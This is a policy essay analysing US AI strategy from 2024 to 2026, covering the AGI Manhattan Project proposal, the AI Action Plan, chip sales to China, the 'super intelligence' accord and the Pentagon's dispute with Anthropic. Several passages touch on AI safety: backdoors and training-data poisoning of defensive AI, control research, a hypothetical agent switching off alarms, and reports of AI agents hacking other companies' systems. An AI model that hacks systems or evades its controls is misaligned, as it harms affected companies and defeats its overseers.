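Export controls were the other obvious alternative, and the commissioners strongly supported them. Another of their ten key recommendations was to hire more enforcement agents and set up a task force on limiting China's access to advanced technology. They reported that existing controls had made it harder for China to buy and make the best chips. Slowing a rival is another way to stay ahead, and it does not require American developers to hurry. Chinese companies have got around the controls by renting restricted chips through foreign cloud services, but the commissioners could have asked whether closing such gaps would cost less than a national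 race.

### Ball's questions about the project

Ball did not oppose American leadership in AI, but he thought a proposal of this size needed much more explanation. He doubted that large general-purpose models would give a decisive military advantage, since many of the uses in the chapter, such as autonomous drones and target recognition, would probably run on other kinds of AI. He suggested that AGI might be more like electricity or computers. Every modern military depends on both, but a Manhattan Project for electricity sounds odd because electricity's value comes from thousands of uses.

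He also questioned whether the United States would win a race run by governments. He quoted Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, who thought that China could build a gigawatt data centre in perhaps six months and gather its scattered chips there if its leaders decided to. China had not yet done this, but an American crash programme might persuade it to, as in a security dilemma. The United States would then have given up a commercial contest it was winning for a state-led one that suited China better.

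Most of his other questions were practical:

- Would the leading AI companies have to merge, and who would choose between their technical approaches?
- Could their many foreign employees work on the project?
- Would the public be able to use the result?
- How could the government unite these companies while bringing antitrust cases against some of them?

Ball also doubted that enormous data centres would be worth their cost, at a time when reports suggested that the next generation of models had disappointed their developers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this doubt is now weaker, but the practical questions are as hard as they were.

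### Gwern's question about winning

In a comment that Lovely reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern accepted for the sake of argument that the United States could beat China to AGI, perhaps by a year or two. He then asked what it would do next, since other countries would race to copy AGI once they knew it was possible. The options he considered included hacking Chinese AI programmes to sabotage them, threatening air strikes on them, selling China a licence, and doing nothing, which would give the United States a year of extraordinary economic growth before China caught up.

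The first two of these could start a war, and the last two give up the advantage. Gwern argued that if the government would not choose any of them, it is unclear what winning the race was for. He thought the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same thing once they knew Germany had no serious bomb programme. The United States got the bomb first, in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

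A supporter of the race could answer that AGI could do AI research, so the first country to have it might improve its systems so quickly that a one-year lead grew to ten years. The advantage would then last without any attack on China. This could be true, but it is the most important claim in the argument, and none of the commissioners made it. The prospect of such a lasting lead would also give China a strong reason to interfere before the project finished, a danger that two later papers, *The Manhattan Trap* and *Superintelligence Strategy*, examine in detail.

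### Helberg's job at Palantir

Martina and Tong reported that Helberg was a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive. Palantir sells data and AI software to the American military and intelligence agencies, so it could reasonably expect to benefit from large new federal spending on AI. That is a good reason not to accept his claim about China without evidence.

Helberg's employer is a weaker reason to dismiss the recommendation than the lack of argument for it. Kuiken told Axios that he was the one who "put this idea on the table", and all twelve commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report.

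### The case for acting before there is proof

Kuiken answered the complaint about evidence by telling his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. Michael Wessel had said something similar at the February hearing, which he co-chaired. He said that "if we can think of it, they have thought of it", and that in his experience a theoretical risk from China soon became a real one.

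Much of this is sensible. China is secretive about its military research, and Stokes himself warned that it might achieve a strategic surprise through secret breakthroughs. Data centres and power stations take years to build, so if AGI did reward whoever came first and the United States waited for proof, the proof might arrive too late. The Manhattan Project began in the same way. Allied scientists feared a German bomb but could not prove that one was coming, and few people would say they should have waited.

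Kuiken's view also gained some support in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came much closer to the best American ones than many people in Washington had expected. But Schriver drew a different lesson, telling Axios that the timing was helpful because the administration was considering tighter export controls. DeepSeek's success also suggests that a follower can catch up quickly, which weakens the premise that being first brings a lasting advantage.

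Kuiken's rule is too broad, because if a lack of evidence is no reassurance, a government could justify a crash programme for any weapon it could imagine. The rule works better for cheap, reversible steps. Under uncertainty, it makes sense to approve power lines early, protect American laboratories from spies and prepare contracts that could start quickly. Stokes also recommended that the intelligence agencies make Chinese military AI a priority and carefully compare the two countries' capabilities. None of these steps commits the United States to a race or gives China the impression that one has begun.

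By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued anyway. If the commissioners wanted to act before they had the evidence, they should have said what evidence would lead them to slow down or stop.

### What Congress and the White House did

Congress did not create the programme. In their next annual report, in November 2025, the commissioners made a similar proposal for quantum technology, asking for a national "Quantum First" goal for 2030.

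The White House later applied the Manhattan Project comparison to AI for scientific research. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as comparable in urgency and ambition to the wartime project. He told the Energy Department, whose national laboratories grew out of that project, to build a platform combining government supercomputers, scientific data and AI. Scientists would use it to train models for research and create AI agents that could test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific and technological challenges, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them.

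Trump also wrote of a race for technological dominance in AI, so his order shares some of the commissioners' reasoning. But he asked the department to solve scientific problems and did not ask it to acquire AGI. The order contained no DX rating and depended on money Congress had already provided or might provide later. It is closer to Ball's view of AI as a general-purpose tool than to the commissioners' view of it as a single prize.

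Congress dealt with AGI more directly in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study how AI might develop towards AGI, how adversaries might use it, and how the department should adopt and oversee such systems. Its report is due by the end of January 2027.

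## The AI Action Plan, July 2025: winning a race

The Trump administration published the AI Action Plan eight months after the U.S.-China commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI. The plan makes the lead argument in its most ambitious form, because it aims for American dominance of AI as a whole. Private companies would compete in this broader race, and the government would remove obstacles for them.

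### The order behind the plan

Trump commissioned the plan on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office. His executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), made it national policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance". The stated purposes were a more competitive economy, a safer country and human flourishing. His advisers had 180 days to submit a plan for achieving this.

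The order names no rival and describes no threat, and the only obstacles it identifies are American. Trump revoked AI policies that he considered barriers to innovation and told agencies to find and remove any others resulting from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. He also wrote that keeping the lead required AI systems free from ideological bias, a requirement that has little to do with foreign countries' AI capabilities.

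Trump had therefore chosen dominance as the goal before asking his advisers for a plan to reach it, and he had not asked them whether the country needed it. The White House published their plan on 23 July, one day after the deadline.

### What the race is for

In the foreword, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. He reasoned that breakthroughs in AI could change the balance of power and that competitors were racing to exploit them. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction, supplied most of the rest of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

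1. AI will bring very large economic and military benefits.
2. The country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap those benefits.
3. Rivals are racing for the same position.
4. Regulation, a weak electricity grid and slow adoption are holding the United States back.
5. Therefore the government should remove these obstacles and spread American technology abroad.

The second step is the most doubtful. The largest industry does not always set the standard, although size does help in some markets, as Nvidia's CUDA software shows. In the 1990s most of the world adopted GSM, a mobile phone standard that European companies and governments had developed together, although the United States had a bigger technology industry. An army also does not need to set world standards to benefit from AI, because it can use a good targeting system whatever software its neighbours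 buy.

Much of the case is about the benefits of AI. The three officials predicted new drugs, materials and sources of energy, and even the reading of ancient scrolls. They called the result "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance". Only about a dozen of the plan's 30 policy headings deal mainly with defence or security. Others cover training for electricians, scientific datasets and fake evidence in court.

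These gains would be worth having even if no country threatened the United States. They are a reason to want a large AI industry, but not evidence that the country would be unsafe without the largest one. Many of them also do not depend on winning the race, since a cancer drug that a Chinese laboratory discovered with AI could also treat American patients.

The comparison with the space race has a similar weakness. The officials wrote that the country had to win the AI race as it had won the space race. The moon landing brought prestige and useful technology, but it did not remove any Soviet missiles. If AI is like the space race, losing would be disappointing but not necessarily dangerous.

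### Three sentences about China

The plan mentions China in only three sentences and one policy heading. It calls for the Commerce Department to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. It also says that China has rapidly built out its electricity grid while American capacity has stagnated. Under the heading, which is about countering Chinese influence, it criticizes Chinese companies for trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. None of these passages describes a Chinese weapon or attack, and the plan does not mention Russia.

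The plan uses "adversary" or "adversaries" 14 times to refer to rival states. Nine of these passages concern the movement of technology, such as who may buy American chips, profit from American research or supply equipment for American data centres. Another says that adversaries "have raced ahead of us" in collecting scientific data, without giving figures. Only one predicts what adversaries will be able to do with AI, near the end of the plan in a discussion of testing American models.

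The AI Action Plan also describes the United States as the global leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and models. It puts rivals ahead only in electricity and scientific data, so its evidence supports building power stations better than it supports alarm about Chinese AI.

Readers easily identified the rival as China. Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) describes the policy as a race with China in which dominance is the foundation of national security. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of supporters' statements, quotes an association of small technology companies praising Trump for countering "China's growing influence". Everyone may already have understood that China was the rival, but this does not establish what China can do.

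### The measures closest to defence

Six parts of the plan most directly concern defence or autonomous AI. The threats the officials cited for them vary widely.

| Part of the plan | Main recommendations | Threat cited |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the armed forces | Automate priority tasks, train staff, arrange emergency access to computing | None beyond the loss of military preeminence |
| Proving ground for AI and autonomous systems | Work out what the Pentagon would need, then set one up | None |
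| Drones and robotics | Invest in manufacturing and identify supply problems | None |
| Secure data centres | New technical standards and more classified computing | Attacks by the most capable foreign states |
| Cyber defence of critical infrastructure | Share warnings and advise companies on AI vulnerabilities | Growing cyber threats and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Export controls | Track chips and restrict more parts of chipmaking machines | Adversaries gaining new military capabilities |

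The AI Action Plan says the United States "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to keep its global military preeminence. This repeats the argument that the country must keep its lead, since preeminence means being stronger than everyone else. The plan asks the Pentagon to list tasks for automation and, once a task is successfully automated, to make the change permanent as quickly as practicable. The list could include operational work as well as office work, and the plan does not specify which tasks a person should keep.

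Permanent automation also makes more sense for some tasks than for others. Clerks can probably sort out the backlog if software that orders spare parts fails, but if software that plans air operations fails during a war, the staff may have forgotten how to do the job without it. A military that expects an enemy to attack its networks has a reason to keep its staff in practice.

Two other requests are more closely connected to an actual conflict. The plan directs the Pentagon to negotiate agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing in a national emergency. Unlike the DX rating that the U.S.-China commissioners wanted, these agreements would not give the Pentagon first claim on a supplier's chips in peacetime. The plan also calls for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI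 for national security, and to adjust American programmes accordingly. Such comparisons could supply the evidence about rivals that the plan lacks, although much of it would probably be secret.

The plan has only one sentence on the proving ground. Breaking Defense called it perhaps the most intriguing of the Pentagon recommendations, "albeit vague". Officials described it as virtual but wanted the Pentagon to work out its geographic requirements, so they may have meant a simulator linked to physical test ranges. The Pentagon had already tested AI pilots against human ones, according to Defense One (2025), but had no continuous virtual environment for such tests. A simulator could run a drone swarm through thousands of battles with different weather and jamming, which would be too slow and expensive with real aircraft, but it would miss any problem its designers had not thought to simulate.

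Drones appear in a section on manufacturing, alongside self-driving cars. The plan says it is crucial that the United States and its allies be world-class producers, but the only military reason it gives is that some of the technology has defence applications. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones and many of their parts, and China could stop selling them in a war. That is a good reason to build factories in friendly countries, but the plan does not mention it. It also does not discuss whether drones should choose their own targets. The word "autonomous" occurs only twice in the text, once for drones and once in the name of the proving ground.

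The case for secure data centres is the most clearly defensive of the six. Intelligence agencies will probably use AI on some of their most sensitive data, and foreign spies will want both the data and the models. Better security helps protect both, however capable China's models are, and it doesn't require dominance in AI or autonomous systems.

In cyber defence, the Action Plan predicts that AI will improve the tools of both attackers and defenders. It gives particular attention to critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, because many owners have little money for security. It says defensive AI could help these owners stay ahead of new threats, and proposes a centre where they could share warnings. It does not make the speed argument that was prominent in 2021. It also warns that a defender's AI creates new weaknesses. An attacker can poison its training data, for example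 by adding malicious files labelled as harmless, so that it later lets similar files through. A water company that buys such software may need an expert to monitor it, and may struggle to pay for one.

Export controls work by slowing rivals down. The AI Action Plan proposed exploring ways to check where advanced chips are, because smugglers can ship them to China through Malaysia. One method is to measure how quickly a chip replies to a computer in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested.

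The AI Action Plan also proposed restricting exports of components for chipmaking machines, many of which Chinese companies could still buy separately. Allies were to adopt the same controls, and the United States could use tariffs against those that sold China the restricted goods.

### Unpredictable AI and the case for testing it

The AI Action Plan says that the most advanced models are poorly understood. Technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes its behaviour hard to predict and hard to rely on where lives are at stake. The plan recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research tries to find out what is happening inside a model. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within limits even if it behaves badly, and robustness research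 tries to make it work when someone is attempting to fool it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the plan justifies this research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use for national security. The reasoning resembles Jake Sullivan's claim that safety helps agencies adopt AI. It also creates a problem for the plan's call to adopt AI aggressively, because if the military needs breakthroughs before it can rely on AI where lives are at stake, it should wait for them in those areas. The plan asks for research and adoption at the same time, without making either depend on the other.

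The AI Action Plan also called for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. CAISI was to check foreign models too, including for hidden "backdoors" that might let another government control or disrupt them.

The AI Action Plan makes one prediction about adversaries' capabilities and uses it to justify testing American models. Because the United States leads in AI, the plan says, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have in the near future. This is a sensible reason for tests, because if they show that an American model can help design a pathogen, officials can start preparing for a Chinese or Russian model that does the same.

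But the prediction weakens the case for dominance. If adversaries soon get whatever American developers have, being ahead gives the United States little more than time to prepare. The country would have to use that time to build defences that still work after rivals catch up. The plan includes one such defence, which can stop a terrorist whether his AI model is American or Chinese. It requires federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences.

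Releasing open-weight models may also shorten the American lead. Anyone can download and modify these models, and the plan encourages developers to release them partly because they could become global standards. Elsewhere in the plan, officials wanted to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. A Chinese company that downloads an American model is doing that, and the U.S.-China commissioners had already reported such cases. The officials may have thought that wider influence outweighed this drawback, but they did not compare the two.

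### Dominance and defence

Dominance is a much larger aim than defence. Two countries can both have enough air defences to protect their cities, but they cannot both dominate AI. Chinese leaders who read Trump's foreword would have trouble seeing the American programme as a precaution, and the security dilemma would be harder to escape than if each side wanted only to protect itself.

The administration answered that economic and military strength go together. In his first major speech, Kratsios described "a strategy of both promotion and protection", according to R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. On this view, growth pays for weapons and the military uses commercial models in its operations, so officials who wait for a specific threat before supporting the industry will act too late. In a Paris speech that the plan quotes, Vice President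 Vance had said that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations.

History offers some support for this, since American factories were a large part of why the Allies won the Second World War. But the answer supports a strong AI industry in general. It does not explain why leadership in only some areas, or rough parity with China, would leave the country unable to defend itself. It also makes almost any policy that helps companies look like a security policy. Axios (2025) concluded that the plan let industry move as fast as it wanted, "all in the name of global competition".

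The plan hardly considers internationally agreed limits on AI as an alternative to racing. It objects that too many international proposals have involved burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct or Chinese influence over standards. These are complaints about particular proposals, and the plan does not repeat the 2021 commission's objections about cheating and verification.

### Selling chips to China

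The AI Action Plan says that advanced computing enables "novel military capabilities" and that the United States should therefore deny it to adversaries. The administration's chip sales are hard to reconcile with this position.

In April 2025 the Trump administration had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export limits. In mid-July, about a week before the plan came out, it decided to let sales resume. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's computing power, in return for 25%. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. In January 2026 the Commerce Department put the H200 decision into its rules, replacing a presumption that it would refuse licences with a case-by-case review.

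Officials gave two main replies. The first was that China would not get the best chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best. The second was that if Chinese developers could buy American chips, they would keep depending on American technology, whereas a ban would send their business to Huawei. Sacks made this argument too.

The second reply has some merit, since a captive market of Chinese customers would help Huawei improve its weaker software. The plan uses similar reasoning about friendly countries, warning that if the United States does not sell them AI, they will turn to its rivals. But it offers those exports only to countries willing to join an American alliance meant to compete with China.

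The first reply was weaker by December, because the H200 is much closer to the frontier. A buyer can also make up for slower chips by using more of them. This takes more electricity, but according to the plan, China has been rapidly building out its grid. Dependence on Nvidia's software would not stop the Chinese military from using a model that a company had already trained on Nvidia's chips.

Defenders of the sales can argue that computing power matters less to military strength than the plan claims, or that weakening Huawei is worth the military risk. Either argument makes the threat less urgent, or at least easier to trade off against other goals. The government's share of the revenue also suggests a less urgent threat, because a payment may justify selling a slightly dangerous product, but not helping an enemy build weapons that the country has no other way to resist.

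### From dominance to "super intelligence"

The Action Plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It anticipates further breakthroughs and calls for Americans to make them, but it describes no single invention that would decide the contest, as Trump was doing by September 2026.

Before then, Trump's statements on AI mostly followed the plan. In the National Security Strategy of December 2025, he called for American technology and standards to lead the world in AI, and listed AI and autonomous systems among the fields that would decide future military power. The same month, he signed an order against costly and inconsistent state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect American innovation.

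Kratsios took the argument to an AI summit in India in February 2026, where he rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the former U.S.-China commissioner and by then an under secretary of state, joined him. The delegation offered American technology to allies as a route to sovereignty. But a country that runs its hospitals on American chips and models still depends on a foreign supplier, even if it may prefer that to depending on China.

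The administration also became more interested in reviewing powerful models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for these reviews, but officials did not publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump in September to release the framework and objected to the confidential process. Secrecy makes sense for some test results, such as instructions for a cyber attack, but is harder to justify for the rules of the review.

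Later that month, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump refused to put "brakes" on AI. He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the summit had made some progress and the two governments had just announced a dialogue on AI. On 29 September he told a White House audience that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there was "probably not going to be" a second place, as reported in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

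Trump's claim that second place does not exist is close to the first-to-AGI argument, and much stronger than anything in the plan. It implies that a country with the second-largest AI ecosystem would have nothing, when it would still have companies, chips and an army that used AI. Trump gave no reason why a rival could not catch up, and his officials had predicted in 2025 that adversaries would soon have AI with the same risks as American models.

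On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allowed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass the best human minds, whereas the legal definition of AI in Trump's January 2025 order is broad enough to cover a spam filter. If the new term replaces the old one but keeps its definition, it will be impossible to say what a country has to build to win the race.

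### The White House Accord

Trump made these remarks while signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains more explicit safety commitments from companies than the Action Plan does. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president also signed it. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, including for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to make sure the models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check these controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent committee of each company's board would oversee the process.

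The agreement is one page long and not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The text names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could honour it with very different tests. It leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law.

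An agreement among American companies can still reduce some of the pressure to hurry. If OpenAI knows that Anthropic and Google are also waiting for an auditor, it loses less by waiting. But the accord does not cover Chinese developers. Trump's claim about second place undermines the promise he and the companies were signing, because a company that believed the claim would find it hard to delay a model while a Chinese rival continued.

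The accord followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems. The danger in these cases came from American AI that its developers had failed to control, and a larger lead over China would not have prevented it.

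## The Pentagon's AI strategy, January 2026: the risk of moving too slowly

The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum of 9 January 2026, is more open than the Action Plan about accepting risk in return for speed. In it, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins".

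### A race against nobody in particular

Hegseth referred to "adversaries", "the enemy" and an "AI arms race", but he did not name the country the United States was racing. He described no foreign weapon and no attack that American forces could not stop. He told the military to build on the existing American lead, and listed advantages in computing, AI models, capital markets and data from two decades of operations.

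The strategy applies the lead argument to the armed forces. The speed argument hardly appears, because Hegseth mostly used "speed" to mean how quickly the department adopts and improves AI. For example, he wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers.

There are good reasons for wanting fast updates. In Ukraine, each side has changed its drones and jammers within weeks to counter the other's, so a drone with year-old software may be useless. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has also argued that the department historically made too little use of AI. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the foreign policy think tank FPRI, explains how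 the strategy might work against China. Chinese leaders can centrally direct civilian AI into military use, whereas the Pentagon is a federation of services and agencies. A few fast projects could clear away shared obstacles, such as closed databases, and push the rest of the department to copy them. The United States would then beat China by learning faster, without matching its mobilisation.

### What "imperfect alignment" leaves out

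Hegseth judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how far a system does what its developers and users intend. An agent told to reduce false alarms on a network would be badly misaligned if it switched the alarms off. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and Hegseth's sentence comes just before an order about measuring how quickly projects deliver. He may partly have meant that nobody should wait for every office to agree.

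The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes him to mean the alignment of AI systems. If that reading is right, the comparison rests on several assumptions. The article also reports that a later strategy for AI on warships and with Marine units adopted the same trade-off.

Better alignment often requires weeks or months of testing. But an unreliable system also wastes time if soldiers have to check everything it produces or stop using it.

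Another assumption is that the department can correct mistakes after deployment. Hegseth wanted to put AI in operators' hands, collect feedback within days and send out improvements. This is a good way to develop a tool that drafts supply reports, but if targeting software mistakes a civilian building for a barracks, an attack could kill the people inside before anyone corrects the error.

The comparison also depends on the risks ranking the same way for every system. Suppose that testing takes three months, each month of delay loses the military 1 unit of whatever it values, and the tests cut the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 2%. Waiting loses 3 units and avoids an expected loss of 0.08 × *L*, where *L* is the damage from a failure, so it is worthwhile if *L* is more than 37.5. If a failure in software that forecasts demand for spare parts would do 5 units of damage, testing avoids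 an expected loss of only 0.4 units, and the department should go ahead without it. If a failure in software that recommends targets would do 200 units of damage, testing avoids an expected loss of 16 units, and the department should wait.

The harm from delay also depends on how close the rival is. If the United States has the lead Hegseth described, taking three months to test a targeting system should harm it less than the same delay would harm a country that was behind.

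Hegseth gave no evidence for his ranking of the risks. He cited no battle that an army had lost by adopting AI too slowly, no test results, and no estimate of how fast rivals were moving. He told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". A month's delay can lead to many deaths in a war, so the comparison makes delay seem dangerous without evidence that it is. The United States was at war with Iran within about two months, which makes the instruction more reasonable for systems that its forces needed there. But that war does little to justify applying the same rule to every project in a race with no end date.

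Hegseth's measures of success have a similar gap, because he did not ask anyone to count failures. Project leaders must report every month on how quickly they deploy AI. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact" and wanted future funding to depend mainly on these and on how much people use each system.

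### The projects and the time people would have

Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each under one accountable leader who had to show progress to senior officials every month. The projects' first users had to demonstrate them by 9 July 2026. Each service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to follow these seven. Hegseth did not require anyone to publish the results.

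Five of the seven involve autonomous AI or could speed up decisions about weapons. Hegseth did not specify at what point a person must decide in any of them, so the last column below gives only a rough estimate of how long a person might have to decide.

| Project | What it is supposed to do | Time a person might have |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Let elite combat units and technology companies discover, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI | Seconds, if a swarm is attacking |
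| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for battle management and decision support | Days when planning a campaign, possibly seconds during a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Speed up simulations used to develop and operate AI | As long as necessary, since nobody is in danger |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Hours |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop AI agents for the department's office work | Usually hours or more |

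Hegseth's description of Swarm Forge mentions swarms only in the name and does not mention drones. However, the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* lists "AI-powered swarms" among the things the projects will develop. Directive 3000.09 applies to such weapons, but its flexible standard does not specify whether a commander must approve each drone's target or only the swarm's attack as a whole.

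It is less clear whether the directive's reviews would cover Agent Network, because an agent that only recommends targets is not a weapon, even if an officer approves two hundred of its recommendations in an afternoon. Annett and Giordano think the department's rapid adoption of commercial AI amounts to a "reconfiguration of decision-making authority". Agent Network could cause such a shift without anyone formally authorizing the AI to decide.

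### Replicator, which had a rival and a number

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, made a much more specific version of the argument from threats in August 2023, when she announced a drone programme called Replicator. She presented it as an answer to China's advantage in mass, meaning its ability to put more ships, missiles and people into a war in the Pacific. Building as many warships as China would take decades, so Hicks proposed fielding large numbers of cheap air and sea drones that commanders could accept losing. The target was several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, by August 2025 at the latest.

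The department missed its target. Press reports in 2025 put the number of drones it had received in the hundreds, and described systems that were unreliable, too expensive or slow to manufacture. The department also had trouble finding software that could control drones from different companies together. It moved the work to a new group within Special Operations Command.

Replicator partly supports Hegseth's argument, because it shows that the Pentagon can fail to deliver in time even when senior officials make a programme a priority. But the reported causes were mostly problems with production, cost and reliability, and had little to do with excessive caution about alignment. If some of the drones did not work properly, accepting more imperfection would have sped up delivery without making them more useful against China.

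Hicks's target also let outsiders see that the programme had fallen short. Hegseth set many deadlines for his officials but did not specify a number of drones or a threat the drones must be able to defeat, so it will be harder to tell whether his strategy has made the country safer.

### Contracts for any lawful use

AI companies usually have policies on what customers may do with their models. Hegseth wanted models free from policies "that may limit lawful military applications" and gave the department until 8 July 2026 to add "any lawful use" language to its contracts for AI services.

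The demand for contracts that allow any lawful use has a reasonable basis. Unlike a company's executives, a government that misuses its army can be voted out, and an officer should not discover during an operation that her software blocks a lawful action. But few laws address this technology. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and government agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A contract for any lawful use therefore leaves many limits to the department's own policies, which a secretary can change.

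### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had already refused these terms. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but talks over putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform broke down that September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The department wanted Claude for all lawful uses. Anthropic said in a later court filing that it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

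Anthropic's chief executive did not dispute the threat from rivals. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, arguing that today's best AI is not reliable enough for them. According to DW, he argued on surveillance that AI can in a few cases undermine democratic values. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and said his exceptions covered broad areas of use and did not interfere in operations. As far as he knew, they had not held up the armed forces' use of Claude.

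Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, the two exceptions would have restricted the department little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who sets the limits.

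Thayer (2026), defending the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, argued that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Phrases such as "fully autonomous" are also unclear in borderline cases. A company and a general could disagree about whether the ban covers a ship's drone defences, and the general would not want to resolve that dispute with the company during an attack. A contract could reduce this problem by exempting defences against incoming weapons, as Directive 3000.09 partly does.

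The department threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department's chief information officer then ordered Claude removed from department systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

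The finding about less intrusive measures is the weakest part of this. The department could have let the contract end and bought from someone else, and Annett and Giordano note that it was already planning to put Grok, a rival model, on its classified and unclassified networks. The department also kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog post citing CNBC. This suggests that the danger was not immediate, though it does not prove that officials thought Claude was safe, because replacing software during a war is difficult.

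### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. District Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department gets vital AI "during an active military conflict". The war with Iran thus made the court more reluctant to intervene, although the dispute had begun months before the fighting.

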